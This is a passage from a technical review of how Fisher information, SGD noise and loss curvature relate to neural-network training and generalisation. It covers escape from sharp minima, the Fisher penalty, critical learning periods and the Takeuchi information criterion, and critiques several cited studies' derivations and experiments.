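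The fit is impressive for quantities measured in such different ways, but it supports the theory less strongly than the R² suggests. Both quantities rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate across checkpoints. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The theory predicts that the number of *bits* per weight is linear in λ, namely (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of intervals, so the two can't both be linear in λ, though both can look linear over a narrow range. With ε = 0.5 the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, since λ can't exceed d/2, but even a grid with two values needs one bit. The formula holds for tiny ε, where the constants it leaves out stop mattering. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are the sensitivity of the estimates to their settings and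 the likely gap between estimated and true values.

Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with a squaring activation, which are small enough for exact formulas, to add numbers modulo a prime p. Networks on this task often show "grokking", where they memorise the training examples early and suddenly begin to generalise much later. In the typical case, each hidden unit has 3p weights and contributes (3p − 1)/2 to λ, because rescaling removes one direction per unit. For p = 97, the contribution is 145 instead of 145.5, so rescaling alone hardly lowers the complexity, while units that vanish or duplicate each other lower it much more.

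Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising region of weight space with a larger λ to a generalising region with a smaller one, and the estimated values of λ tracked the onset of generalisation during training. The theory explains why a Bayesian would prefer the generalising region once there is enough data. It doesn't predict when SGD will get there, which they treat as a separate question about training dynamics.

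## How training changes Fisher information

Many settings of the weights fit a training set equally well, and their Fisher information can differ greatly. Achille and colleagues argue that SGD tends to end up at settings with low Fisher information because its gradients are noisy. Their claim that SGD also lowers Shannon information depends on this tendency.

### The escape argument

Keskar and colleagues had suggested that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima. The Eyring–Kramers law from statistical physics makes this idea quantitative. It gives the average time that noise takes to carry the weights over a barrier into another minimum, if the noise is equally strong in every direction. For a minimum w* whose lowest exit is a saddle point wₛ, the time is proportional to

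√( |det H(wₛ)| / det H(w*) ) · exp( (L_D(wₛ) − L_D(w*)) / T ).

The temperature T is ηc/(2B), where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and c is the variance of one example's gradient in each direction. Achille and colleagues replace H with F, which turns the formula into the exponential of a difference in "free energy" divided by T, where the free energy is L_D(w) + (T/2) log det F(w). The free energy has the same form as the trade-off between loss and stored information, with T in place of β/N.

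Suppose a model with one weight has two minima of equal loss, with curvatures 100 and 1, on either side of the same barrier. SGD escapes from the sharp minimum ten times as fast, so at any temperature T it spends about a tenth as long there as in the flat one. For SGD to spend equal time in both, the sharp minimum's loss would have to be 0.023 nats lower at T = 0.01, but only 0.0023 nats lower at T = 0.001. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch raises T, so SGD can favor the flat minimum despite a larger gap in training loss.

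Replacing H with F is also awkward here, because F can't have the negative eigenvalue that H has at a saddle point, and F's log-determinant is minus infinity for ReLU networks.

### Noise that follows the curvature

The noise in SGD is far from equal in all directions. Achille and colleagues say the formula therefore does not apply to SGD, and they rely on later work that extends it to unequal noise. In their view, only the tendency towards flatter minima at higher temperature matters. Balsubramani adds that the steady state of SGD does minimise a free energy, but the training loss is the right potential in that free energy only if the noise is equal in all directions.

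Near a minimum, the covariance of a mini-batch gradient is C/B, where C is the covariance of per-example gradients and B is the batch size. In a direction with curvature h and gradient variance C_h, SGD with a small learning rate η spreads the weights around the minimum with variance ηC_h/(2Bh). If C_h is the same in every direction, the weights spread less in sharp directions. If C equals the Hessian H, the variance is η/(2B) in every direction, sharp or flat.

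The effective temperature is then ηh/(2B), which grows with the curvature h and appears in the exponential factor of the escape time. With η/B = 0.001 and a barrier of 0.02, doubling the curvature from 5 to 10 reduces this factor from 2,981 to 55, if the noise stays equally strong all the way to the barrier. If the noise did not depend on curvature, the same doubling would shorten the escape time only by a factor of 1.4.

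In practice, the SGD noise covariance C doesn't equal the Hessian H. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the two can't be proportional in general, since doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C. They derive that C is proportional to the average *square* of the single-example Hessians. For instance, a training example with loss ½h(w − m)² has Hessian h and gradient h(w − m), so its squared gradient grows with h².

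Within fully connected layers, they found that the diagonal entries of C grew as a power of those of H. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and above 1 for cross-entropy, and their theory bounds it between 1 and 2. With an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance, which makes sharp minima even easier to leave.

In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues assumed that the noise covariance is proportional to F and concluded that SGD favours minima with a low tr(F⁻¹H). But the steady-state distribution they propose, proportional to exp(−B·L_D/η), solves their own equation only if F is a multiple of the identity, which means the noise is equal in every direction. The probability of ending in a given basin then depends only on the determinant of H, as they acknowledge. F enters their result because they multiply and divide by its determinant,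 then drop the factor they divided by as if it were the same at every minimum.

Their measurements support part of the assumption. The diagonals of the noise covariance and F were almost parallel, with cosines of at least 0.984. They also report that the noise covariance equalled (η/B)F to within 1% on MNIST at four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. Gradient noise at given weights doesn't depend on the learning rate, so they probably rescaled one of the matrices before comparing them.

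### When SGD prefers sharper weights

A different analysis of SGD needs no barriers. For a small learning rate, SGD behaves roughly as if it were minimising

L_D(w) + (η/4) · E‖mini-batch gradient‖².

At a minimum of the loss, the extra term equals η·Tr(C)/(4B), which is also the average amount by which the noise raises the loss in a quadratic valley. On this account, SGD is biased toward a low trace of C, and toward a low trace of F only if the two traces are correlated.

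*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem exactly for deep linear networks with noisy labels. SGD picks the flattest solution if the label noise is equally strong in every output, but otherwise it can pick an arbitrarily sharp one.

A network with three weights is enough to show this. Let one hidden weight a feed two output weights b₁ and b₂, so that the outputs are ab₁x and ab₂x, where x has a mean square of 1. The correct outputs are x and 0, and the labels add noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂². Every setting with ab₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 fits equally well, and

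Tr(F) = 1/a² + 2a²,

Tr(C) = σ₁²/a² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)a².

| Label noise variances | a² that minimises Tr(C) | Tr(F) there | Lowest possible Tr(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 and 99 | 0.10 | 10.2 | 2.83 |

In the second row, SGD moves to weights that compute the same function with 3.6 times the necessary Fisher information. Noise in the second output produces large gradients for b₂, which SGD reduces by shrinking a.

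Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks, including transformers, where more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. The sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent. If a network fits every label exactly under squared error, C is zero and this mechanism doesn't bias training toward any solution.

### Batch size and the moment of commitment

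Achille and colleagues tested the temperature prediction by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. After 30 epochs, the networks trained with small batches had a much lower trace of F. Ahmed and colleagues report similar results for the trace of H at a fixed learning rate of 0.01.

| Batch size | MNIST: trace of H | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: trace of H | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
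|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 | 98.5% | 299 | 77.3% |
| 128 | 24.6 | 98.1% | 826 | 80.3% |
| 512 | 143.7 | 97.7% | 1,659 | 76.6% |

Flatter networks were more accurate on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. When Ahmed and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the highest rate produced the flattest network and the worst accuracy, 60.9%, compared with 80.7% for the best run.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the noise, because smaller batches again mean more updates in the same number of epochs. In the small-batch MNIST run, the trace fell from 30.8 after five epochs to 0.4 after twenty, so some of the difference between batch sizes may come from how far training had progressed.

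In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MNIST with SGD, saved copies along the way, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent has no mini-batch noise, so it descends into whichever valley the copy is in. Copies saved later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss, up to a "freezing time" after which they all ended in much the same place. The network had usually frozen by the time it reached 100% training accuracy.

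The flatness measure is the inverse geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of H, so it is similar to a log-determinant. Across learning rates η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, a higher η/B delayed freezing and led to flatter final weights, while test accuracy hardly varied.

In Yang and colleagues' two-valley model, the long-run bias toward the flatter valley gets stronger as the noise weakens, because the difference in effective temperature matters more. But weak noise also makes the weights stop crossing between valleys early in training, so they never get near the long-run distribution. High noise helps by keeping them moving for longer.

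### The early surge

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues had already measured the trace of F early in training. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet and ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several learning rates, and recorded the trace when the training loss first fell below a fixed threshold. This happened between the second and seventh epochs, roughly when the trace peaked. Runs with a lower early trace ended with higher test accuracy, although most runs reached about 99% training accuracy. Varying the batch size on the two CIFAR datasets gave the same pattern.

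The trace of the Fisher information matrix surged in the first epochs when the learning rate was small. For VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100, it peaked at 148 with a small rate and 51 with a tuned one. For DenseNet, another image classifier, the peaks were 98 and 25. To check whether the tuned run had a similar but briefer surge, Jastrzębski and colleagues computed the trace at every step for a small convolutional network. With the tuned rate, the trace never came close to the small-rate peak.

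Their explanation is based on stability and doesn't require gradient noise. In a direction with curvature h, a step of full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the weights diverge if h exceeds 2/η. Curvature tends to rise early in training until it gets close to this limit. The limit is about 63 for a learning rate of 0.0316, the tuned value for one of their networks, and 2,000 for a rate of 0.001.

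### The Fisher penalty

A correlation across learning rates doesn't show that Fisher information affects generalisation, since the learning rate changes many other things. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate small and lowered the trace of F directly, by adding a "Fisher penalty" to the loss. It works as follows:

1. Take the mini-batch of B examples and draw a label for each from the network's own predictions.
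2. Compute the gradient of the loss with these sampled labels, averaged over the mini-batch.
3. Add α times the squared length of this average gradient to the training loss, where α sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Recompute the gradient of the penalty every ten steps, and reuse the latest one in between.

The score averages to zero when labels are sampled from the model, so the cross terms between examples also average to zero, and the expected squared length in step 3 is exactly Tr(F)/B. Averaging over the mini-batch first avoids computing a separate gradient for each example. The shortcuts made little difference to test accuracy on the small convolutional network, which was 80.0% with them and 79.7% when penalising a single example's gradient at every step.

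Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the Fisher penalty with penalties on three gradients: the gradient with respect to the input image, the mini-batch gradient with the true labels, and the mini-batch gradient with uniformly random labels. The experiments used learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the tuned ones. The next table gives the peak trace of F and the test accuracy for two of their five settings.

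| Training | VGG-11, CIFAR-100: peak Tr(F) | Accuracy | Small network, CIFAR-10: peak Tr(F) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rate | 50.9 | 45.86% | 24.2 | 76.94% |
| Small rate | 148.2 | 36.86% | 52.1 | 71.32% |
| Small rate, input-gradient penalty | 103.0 | 45.26% | 48.0 | 75.68% |
| Small rate, true-label penalty | 58.5 | 47.35% | 25.0 | 75.73% |
| Small rate, Fisher penalty | 64.9 | 49.87% | 19.6 | 79.66% |
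| Small rate, random-label penalty | 63.0 | 48.26% | 25.4 | 79.76% |

For VGG-11, the Fisher penalty more than recovered the nine points of accuracy lost to the small learning rate. It also gave higher accuracy than the tuned learning rate in the other four settings, though by only 0.3 points for DenseNet. The penalty also made up for the accuracy lost to a batch ten times larger than usual, raising the small network's accuracy from 73.6% to 78.7%.

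Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the final accuracy was much lower when they switched the penalty on only after many epochs, although a short delay seemed to help. In a separate experiment, they trained two copies of a residual network for 20 epochs, one with strong regularisation and one with weak, and then continued each copy eight times with weak regularisation. The runs that began with a low trace of F ended in flatter minima even though the later training was identical.

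With tuned learning rates and standard data augmentation, the penalty helped in four of five settings. The gains were about five points for VGG-11 and for a Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet, two points for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and 0.4 points for the small network. DenseNet fell from 74.4% to 74.2%, which is within the variation between runs. The penalised runs had an extra hyperparameter to tune, which gives them a slight advantage.

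### What the intervention shows

The experiment shows that something the penalty does early in training improves generalisation, but it is weaker evidence that the cause is a lower trace of F. In the small network, the true-label and random-label penalties led to nearly the same peak trace (25.0 and 25.4), but their accuracies differed by four points. The input-gradient penalty led to the same accuracy as the true-label penalty, with almost twice the peak trace. DenseNet was about as accurate with the Fisher penalty as with the tuned learning rate (66.4% and 66.1%), though its peak trace was 2.7 times higher with the penalty.

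The success of the random-label penalty is the hardest result to reconcile with the Fisher interpretation. When a network gives 100 classes equal probability, labels sampled from its predictions have the same distribution as random labels. When it gives its top class a probability of 0.999, the average squared prediction error is 0.002 with sampled labels and about a thousand times larger, 1.98, with random ones. The random-label penalty therefore stops measuring Fisher information once the network becomes confident, yet it works about as well as the sampled-label penalty.

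Jastrzębski and colleagues take this as evidence that the early phase, when the two penalties coincide, is important. Another possible explanation is that both penalties work by reducing how strongly the scores depend on the weights (the matrix J in the formula for F), and that the probabilities hardly matter.

The penalty may also help by stopping the network from fitting its whole training set. In the small network, the two most accurate methods finished with training accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6%, while the unpenalised network reached 100%. Noisy-label experiments in the same paper also suggest this. But incomplete fitting can't be the whole explanation, because the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 still reached 99.99% training accuracy with the Fisher penalty and did better (57.1%) than with the tuned learning rate (54.0%).

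### Critical learning periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto linked early training to Fisher information in *Critical learning periods in deep networks* (2019), borrowing the idea of a critical period from animal development. They trained image classifiers on damaged images, such as blurred ones, and then switched to clean ones. If the damage lasted beyond the early epochs, the network never fully recovered, however long it trained afterwards. Training first on upside-down images, which keep their fine detail, had no lasting effect.

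The trace of F rose quickly at the start of training and later fell, and the networks were most sensitive to damage around the time the trace was high. Achille, Rovere and Soatto concluded that a network forms its strong connections early and then loses the ability to reorganise them. Achille and colleagues later described the hypothesis in terms of the loss surface, proposing that a network learns a feature by crossing a narrow, highly curved passage and then moves to a flatter region.

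The damage experiments are good evidence for critical periods, but the rise and fall of F may have a simpler cause. The earlier yes/no classifier with log-odds a·b·x shows the same pattern, although it has no features to reorganise and forgets nothing. If training increases a and b together from 0.1, the trace of F rises with the weights from 0.005 to a peak of about 0.45, when both are near 1.25, and then falls as the classifier becomes confident.

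*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work showed that critical periods occur early in training but did not identify the epoch at which they end. It proposes a way to find that epoch during training, so that one can stop spending resources on techniques such as regularisation once they no longer help. The Fisher penalty also had little effect when it started after the first part of training, which is consistent with an early critical period.

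### Transformers and language models

The experiments on the Fisher penalty used only image classifiers. Recent work on transformers has studied related questions, mostly with other measures or on small models. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in their input, and found tentative signs of a critical period. The possible end of the period roughly coincided with a fall in the estimated local learning coefficient. An earlier study of a similar transformer found that many weights collapse towards zero during such a fall, which could make further learning difficult.

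In-context learning, the ability to solve a new task from examples in the input, can appear early in training and then fade as the model memorises its training tasks. Bernstein and colleagues studied this in small transformers and found that the memorised tasks were stored mainly in weight directions with low Fisher information. Keeping only the directions with high Fisher information in one fully connected layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new tasks. A network can therefore store a lot late in training that adds little to the trace of F, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the trace.

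*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studies pretrained models that continue training on new text. In ordinary training, Fisher information fell on the weights where it had been high, which the paper interprets as forgetting, while weights with low Fisher information remained underused. Its remedy is to choose documents whose gradients mostly move the low-Fisher weights. The paper defines its matrix from one gradient per document, which gives C rather than F unless the model itself wrote the documents. Fisher information could also fall because the model grew more confident, so the fall alone doesn't establish that the model forgot anything.

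## Using Fisher information to predict the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap depends on how far off the weights are and on the curvature, which measures how much the loss rises for an error of a given size. The Takeuchi information criterion (TIC), which Kei Takeuchi published in 1976, combines the two by estimating the gap as Tr(H⁻¹C)/N. Here H is the curvature, N is the number of training examples, and the gradient covariance C accounts for the size of the error in the weights.

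### Deriving the criterion

Let w* be the weights with the lowest loss on new data, and ŵ the weights with the lowest training loss. At w* the gradient averages to zero over all possible examples, but not over the N examples in the training set. That leftover gradient g has covariance C/N. Near w* the training loss is roughly a bowl with curvature H, and the bottom of the bowl is at

ŵ ≈ w* − H⁻¹g.

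Over many training sets, ŵ therefore scatters around w* with covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/N. Multiplying by the curvature and halving gives the average rise in the loss on new data, Tr(H⁻¹C)/(2N). The training loss falls by the same amount between w* and ŵ, because ŵ is at the bottom of the bowl. At w* itself, which doesn't depend on the sample, the two losses agree on average. Adding the two halves gives

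expected gap ≈ Tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

If H and C share their principal directions, a direction with curvature h and gradient variance C_h contributes C_h/(hN) to the predicted gap. When the model's probabilities match the true ones, C equals H and every direction contributes 1/N, however sharp or flat it is. Weights scatter further in a flat direction, but the scatter raises the loss less, and the two effects cancel exactly. The total is then d/N, where d is the number of parameters, as in classical statistics. Flatness alone therefore does not reduce the predicted gap. A flat direction with noisy gradients (h = 0.1, C_h = 1) contributes a thousand times as much as a sharp one with less noisy gradients (h = 10, C_h = 0.1).

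Naganuma and colleagues leave out the 1/N in their main text, though their appendix has the factor of N. The omission doesn't change the ranking of networks trained on the same number of examples, but it makes the predicted gap tens of thousands of times too large for a dataset like CIFAR-10.

### Why curvature alone can't give the gap

In the earlier mean-estimation example, the model assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is 4 in each of ten dimensions, and there are 100 points. H and F are the identity matrix and C is four times the identity, so TIC is 40/100 = 0.4. The exact gap is also 0.4, since, leaving out a constant, the training loss averages 19.8 and the loss on new points averages 20.2.

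| True variance | Trace of F | Trace of C | d/N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

F and H do not change from row to row, so no function of them can predict the last column. The parameter count is right only in the second row, where the model's variance is correct.

### Which data to compute it from

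In the example with variance 4, computing C from the 100 training points gives a TIC of 0.396 on average. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model without each point in turn and tests it on that point, gives 0.402. Naganuma and colleagues cite a classical result that the two methods agree as N grows. TIC is attractive in ordinary statistics mainly because it estimates the gap without held-out data.

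TIC computed on the training set fails for a network that has memorised that set. If a yes/no classifier gives every training label a probability of 0.999, C on the training set is about a thousandth of F, so TIC predicts a gap close to zero whether the labels are real or random. Both copies of the small Inception network from the random-label experiment classified every training image correctly, so TIC would probably have predicted almost no gap for either. The derivation also assumes that ŵ is close to w*, which requires many more examples than weights, but Inception had 33 weights per example.

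The studies of TIC in neural networks therefore compute H and C from held-out data. Anyone with labelled held-out data can measure the gap directly, so TIC computed this way is not a forecast. The experiments can still show whether the formula explains the size of the gap.

### The first tests on neural networks

In 2020, Thomas and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first such test. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 images from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, and computed the matrices from 5,000 test images. In one experiment they varied the hidden layer from 8 to 100 units. In another they kept 70 units and randomised between 0% and 100% of the labels. TIC followed the gap more closely than d/N in both experiments. It also did better than sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input image. In the label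 experiment, d/N can't predict how the gap changes because it is about 2.1 at every noise level.

They then compared TIC with the gap across the five architectures and three datasets they had used to compare H, F and C. TIC estimated the gap very well. The trace of H, computed from the same test images, was much more weakly related to the gap. Replacing H with F in TIC made almost no difference. They reported these results as plots without correlation coefficients, and the networks were tiny.

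The calculation also needed a cutoff, because most eigenvalues of H are close to zero in a trained network and dividing by them lets a few meaningless directions dominate the sum. Thomas and colleagues dropped every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. Lower cutoffs sometimes gave very noisy estimates and higher ones gave estimates that were far too small, so the agreement in absolute size depends partly on this choice.

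Some of the agreement is also built in, because confident wrong answers on new images add much more to the trace of C than confident right ones. Suppose a yes/no classifier gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.99 on every image, and the gradient of the log-odds has the same length for every image. The classifier gets all its training images right and some new ones wrong. In units of that squared length, each new image adds 0.0099 to the trace of F whether the answer is right or wrong, but a right answer adds 0.0001 to the trace of C and a wrong one adds 0.98.

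| Errors on new images | Tr(C)/Tr(F) on new images | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.96 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 9.91 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 19.8 | 0.92 |

Both columns are almost proportional to the error rate. C computed on new images measures how many confident mistakes the network makes, and when the training loss is near zero, the gap is the loss from those mistakes. The calculation doesn't involve how the weights vary from one training set to another. So if C comes from held-out labels, a high correlation between TIC and the gap is weak evidence for the theory behind TIC.

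### The ratio of traces

Inverting H or F is impractical for large networks, so Thomas and colleagues also tried Tr(C)/Tr(F), which needs no inverse. If C is α times F and F has k non-zero eigenvalues, TIC is αk/N, but the ratio of traces is α. (Thomas and colleagues mistakenly write dα for the ratio.) In the mean-estimation example, the ratio is 4 in both ten and a thousand dimensions, while the gap grows from 0.4 to 40. At best, the ratio can rank networks of similar size trained on the same number of examples. Thomas and colleagues found that it worked best when the gap was large and tended to overestimate small gaps, with a different offset for each dataset.

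Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, raised a different objection. In trained classifiers, most eigenvalues of F form a bulk of small values, with roughly one much larger outlier per class. The outliers come from the average gradient of each class, and Papyan argues that they reflect how well the network separates the classes. The bulk comes from variation among images of the same class. With ten classes there are only about ten outliers, so on Papyan's account the bulk dominates both traces, and the ratio does not measure class separation.

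Papyan derives the eigenvalues exactly for an idealised case, logistic regression on classes that are spherical Gaussians with unit variance. Suppose there are ten classes in 1,000 dimensions, each centred 5 units from the origin, and the classifier gives the wrong classes a total probability of 0.1.

| Eigenvalues of F | Number | Size | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 10 | 0.271 | 1.4% |
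| Intermediate group | 80 | 0.049 | 2.0% |
| Bulk | 8,910 | 0.021 | 96.6% |

Moving the clouds apart would enlarge the outliers but hardly change the trace. The size of the bulk does grow with the probability given to wrong classes, and Papyan uses this to explain why the formulas of Thomas and colleagues correlate with the gap.

Papyan expects the separation between outliers and bulk to be a better guide to generalisation. In this example the outliers are 12.9 times the bulk. If the classifier became more confident and gave a probability of only 0.001 to the wrong classes, the trace would shrink more than 90-fold, but the ratio of outliers to bulk would rise only to 13.5. This is an advantage over flatness measures, which make a classifier look simpler when it is only more confident.

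For actual networks, though, the objection is based on the number of eigenvalues, not their size. Ten outliers would contribute as much as 8,910 bulk eigenvalues if each outlier were about 900 times as large as the average bulk eigenvalue, so one has to measure which group contributes more. Papyan also proved the link with misclassification only for the idealised model.

### Networks that behave like linear models

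Naganuma and colleagues proposed a condition under which TIC should work for deep networks. In a very wide network, training has to change each weight only slightly, so the matrix J of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights hardly changes. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its weights:

scores(w) ≈ scores(w₀) + J(w − w₀),

where w₀ are the initial weights. The matrix JJᵀ, which compares every pair of training inputs, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and researchers say that such a network is in the NTK regime. Outside this regime J changes a lot during training, which people describe as the network learning its own features.

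A linear model with cross-entropy loss has one valley instead of many, and Naganuma and colleagues argue that this restores the assumptions behind TIC. One of these is that F has no zero eigenvalues. They infer this from a proof that JJᵀ has none, but the two matrices share only their non-zero eigenvalues. VGG-16 has 134 million weights, and with 50,000 images in ten classes F has at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so more than 99% are zero in any regime. The minimum isn't unique either, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. The support for TIC in these networks therefore comes from the experiments.

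Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks in 15 settings that combined 12 architectures with four datasets. Within each setting, the networks differed in learning rate, momentum and similar choices. None used batch normalisation or data augmentation. The researchers computed the correction term from validation images and correlated it with the gap across the networks in each setting. They used d/N as a rough indicator of closeness to the NTK regime. The next table gives some of the rank correlations between Tr(C)/Tr(F) and the gap. In the table, a "linear network" has no activation functions, and a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output.

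| Network | Dataset | d/N | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| 3 layers, linear, with skip connections | shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 2 layers | shrunken MNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| 6 layers | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 6 layers, linear | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| 6 layers, linear | CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 |
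| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

All ten settings with d/N of at least 2.5 had correlations between 0.59 and 0.98. The traces of H, F and C alone didn't correlate with the gap in these larger settings. This is the clearest evidence that Fisher information has to be combined with gradient noise to predict the gap.

The failures at low d/N are surprising, because in classical theory TIC works best when there are many more examples than weights. Using traces doesn't explain them, since the three-layer network still had a correlation of −0.62 with the exact Tr(F⁻¹C). Hidden units that duplicate or cancel each other may be the cause, since they violate the assumptions of the derivation. The gap may also have been too small to rank. A correctly specified model with d/N = 0.02 has a gap of only 0.02 nats, which sampling noise can easily hide. Naganuma and colleagues also took the absolute value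 of the gap, so a network that did better on the test images than on the training images counted as having a positive gap.

They tested this further in two ways. Training the three-layer linear network on 5% of the shrunken MNIST images raised d/N from 0.02 to 0.36 and the correlation from 0.28 to 0.81. Widening a three-layer network with skip connections raised d/N from 0.02 to 13.9 and the correlation from −0.19 to 0.83. The second result fits the NTK explanation, but the first doesn't fit it well, because using fewer images doesn't make a network wider. Larger generalisation gaps, which are easier to rank, would explain both results. Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that d/N alone doesn't establish the NTK regime, and they leave measuring how much the kernel changes during training to future work.

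High correlations at high d/N may also come from computing TIC with held-out labels. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs and ten times as many weights as examples, the model fits its training labels exactly, so the gap is the loss on new data. TIC computed from new data is about 20 times the gap, whatever the labels are, so the correlation across training sets would be nearly perfect even though the predicted gaps would be far too large. Correlation coefficients can't distinguish this case from one where TIC works as derived, but a plot of predicted against actual gaps on the same scale, with the 1/N included, could.

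Naganuma and colleagues also used TIC to search for good training settings for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10. They stopped unpromising runs early, judging them by either validation loss or TIC. The search kept the run that ended up best when it used TIC, and the third best when it used validation loss. They tested this in only one experimental setting. If their code follows the printed formula, which omits the factor 1/N, the correction term was probably larger than the training loss it was supposed to correct.

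### Batch sizes and optimisers

Sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better when only the batch size varies. Balsubramani trained Wide-ResNet-28-4, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers and batches of 128 and 8,192 images, and compared the largest eigenvalue of H with the gap. Larger batches led to sharper minima and wider gaps, and ResNet-20 showed the same pattern. Across optimisers, the relation reversed. Lion, which uses only the signs of an averaged gradient, ended at the flattest minimum, fitted the training set most closely and had the widest gap.

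Lion fitted the training set closely, which probably made its predictions more certain and so lowered the curvature. The same may have happened when Mason-Williams and colleagues compared forms of regularisation.

Balsubramani's calculation of the curvature spread showed that the PAC-Bayes bound with an isotropic P is vacuous for networks of this size. The bound still ranked networks correctly by generalisation gap across batch sizes. Across optimisers, however, the rank correlation between the KL term and the gap was −0.50 over 12 trained networks, so networks with a better guarantee tended to generalise worse.

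Balsubramani also checked how much of this depends on coordinates. Rescaling a network without changing its function shifted its Hessian statistics by as much as switching optimisers did, so comparing optimisers by the raw Hessian means little. A curvature measure defined on the network's function was unaffected by rescaling. But on ResNet-20, its correlation with the gap had the expected sign with batches of 32 and the opposite sign with batches of 8,192, where the networks were still far from fitting their training data after 50 epochs. The correlation therefore still depends on how far training has gone.

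### A flatness measure for convolutional networks

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, avoid the approximations by looking at one layer. Many convolutional image classifiers end with a layer of filters, a step that averages each filter's output over the whole image, and a softmax. The scores are linear in the weights of that last layer, so its blocks of H and F are equal, and the trace for one image has a simple formula:

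(1 − Σ_k p_k²) · ‖φ‖²,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and φ is the average of the patches of signal that enter the layer. This takes about as much computation as ordinary training. They then adapt relative flatness, one of the two measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues used, to convolutional layers.

Taleghani and colleagues report a strong correlation between their measure and generalisation on standard image benchmarks, and suggest using the measure to decide when to stop training. They also find that retraining only the final classifier of a pretrained network on a new task can make the minimum much sharper, which they attribute to a mismatch between the old features and the new task.

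With two classes, the first factor in the formula is 2q(1−q), where q is the probability of one of them. This factor shrinks as a network becomes more confident, so this measure is also hard to compare across training methods.

### Which comparisons each measure survives

A measure can look good or bad depending on what the experimenter varies.

| Measure | Tracks the gap when one varies | Fails when one varies |
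|---|---|---|
| d/N | the number of weights in a correctly specified model | label noise, or the variance of the data |
| Trace of F or H, or largest eigenvalue of H | batch size, with the optimiser fixed | optimiser, regularisation, scale of the weights |
| Sharpness measures immune to rescaling | batch size or training length, in some studies | regularisation, or optimiser at very large batches |
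| TIC, with H and C from held-out data | width, label noise and architecture in small networks | training settings in some small networks with d/N below 0.1 |
| Tr(C)/Tr(F), from held-out data | training settings, when d/N is at least 2.5 | network size, or training settings when d/N is below 0.1 |

Larger surveys of generalisation measures have reached similar conclusions. Jiang and colleagues compared many measures in 2019 and found that those based on sharpness did best overall, while norms of the weights did poorly, according to both Balsubramani and Naganuma and colleagues. Naganuma and colleagues add that the variance of the gradient was promising but that its performance depended on the architecture. They report that a 2023 re-evaluation by Andriushchenko and colleagues found a weaker and less robust link between sharpness and generalisation. They also cite a 2023 study by Kaur and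 colleagues, in which higher learning rates and sharpness-aware minimisation lowered the largest eigenvalue of H at all batch sizes, but the benefit for generalisation disappeared with large batches.

A 2026 study by Nakai and colleagues, including Naganuma, casts the most doubt on TIC. According to a summary by Naganuma and colleagues, it evaluated over 40 measures on 10,000 training configurations and found none that predicted generalisation in every setting. Information criteria, which include TIC, often had negligible predictive power when the new data came from the same source as the training data, but could become highly predictive when the source changed. This is hard to reconcile with the correlations above 0.9 in the TIC experiments. The difference may arise because those experiments only compared networks with the same architecture and dataset, and excluded batch normalisation and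 augmentation.

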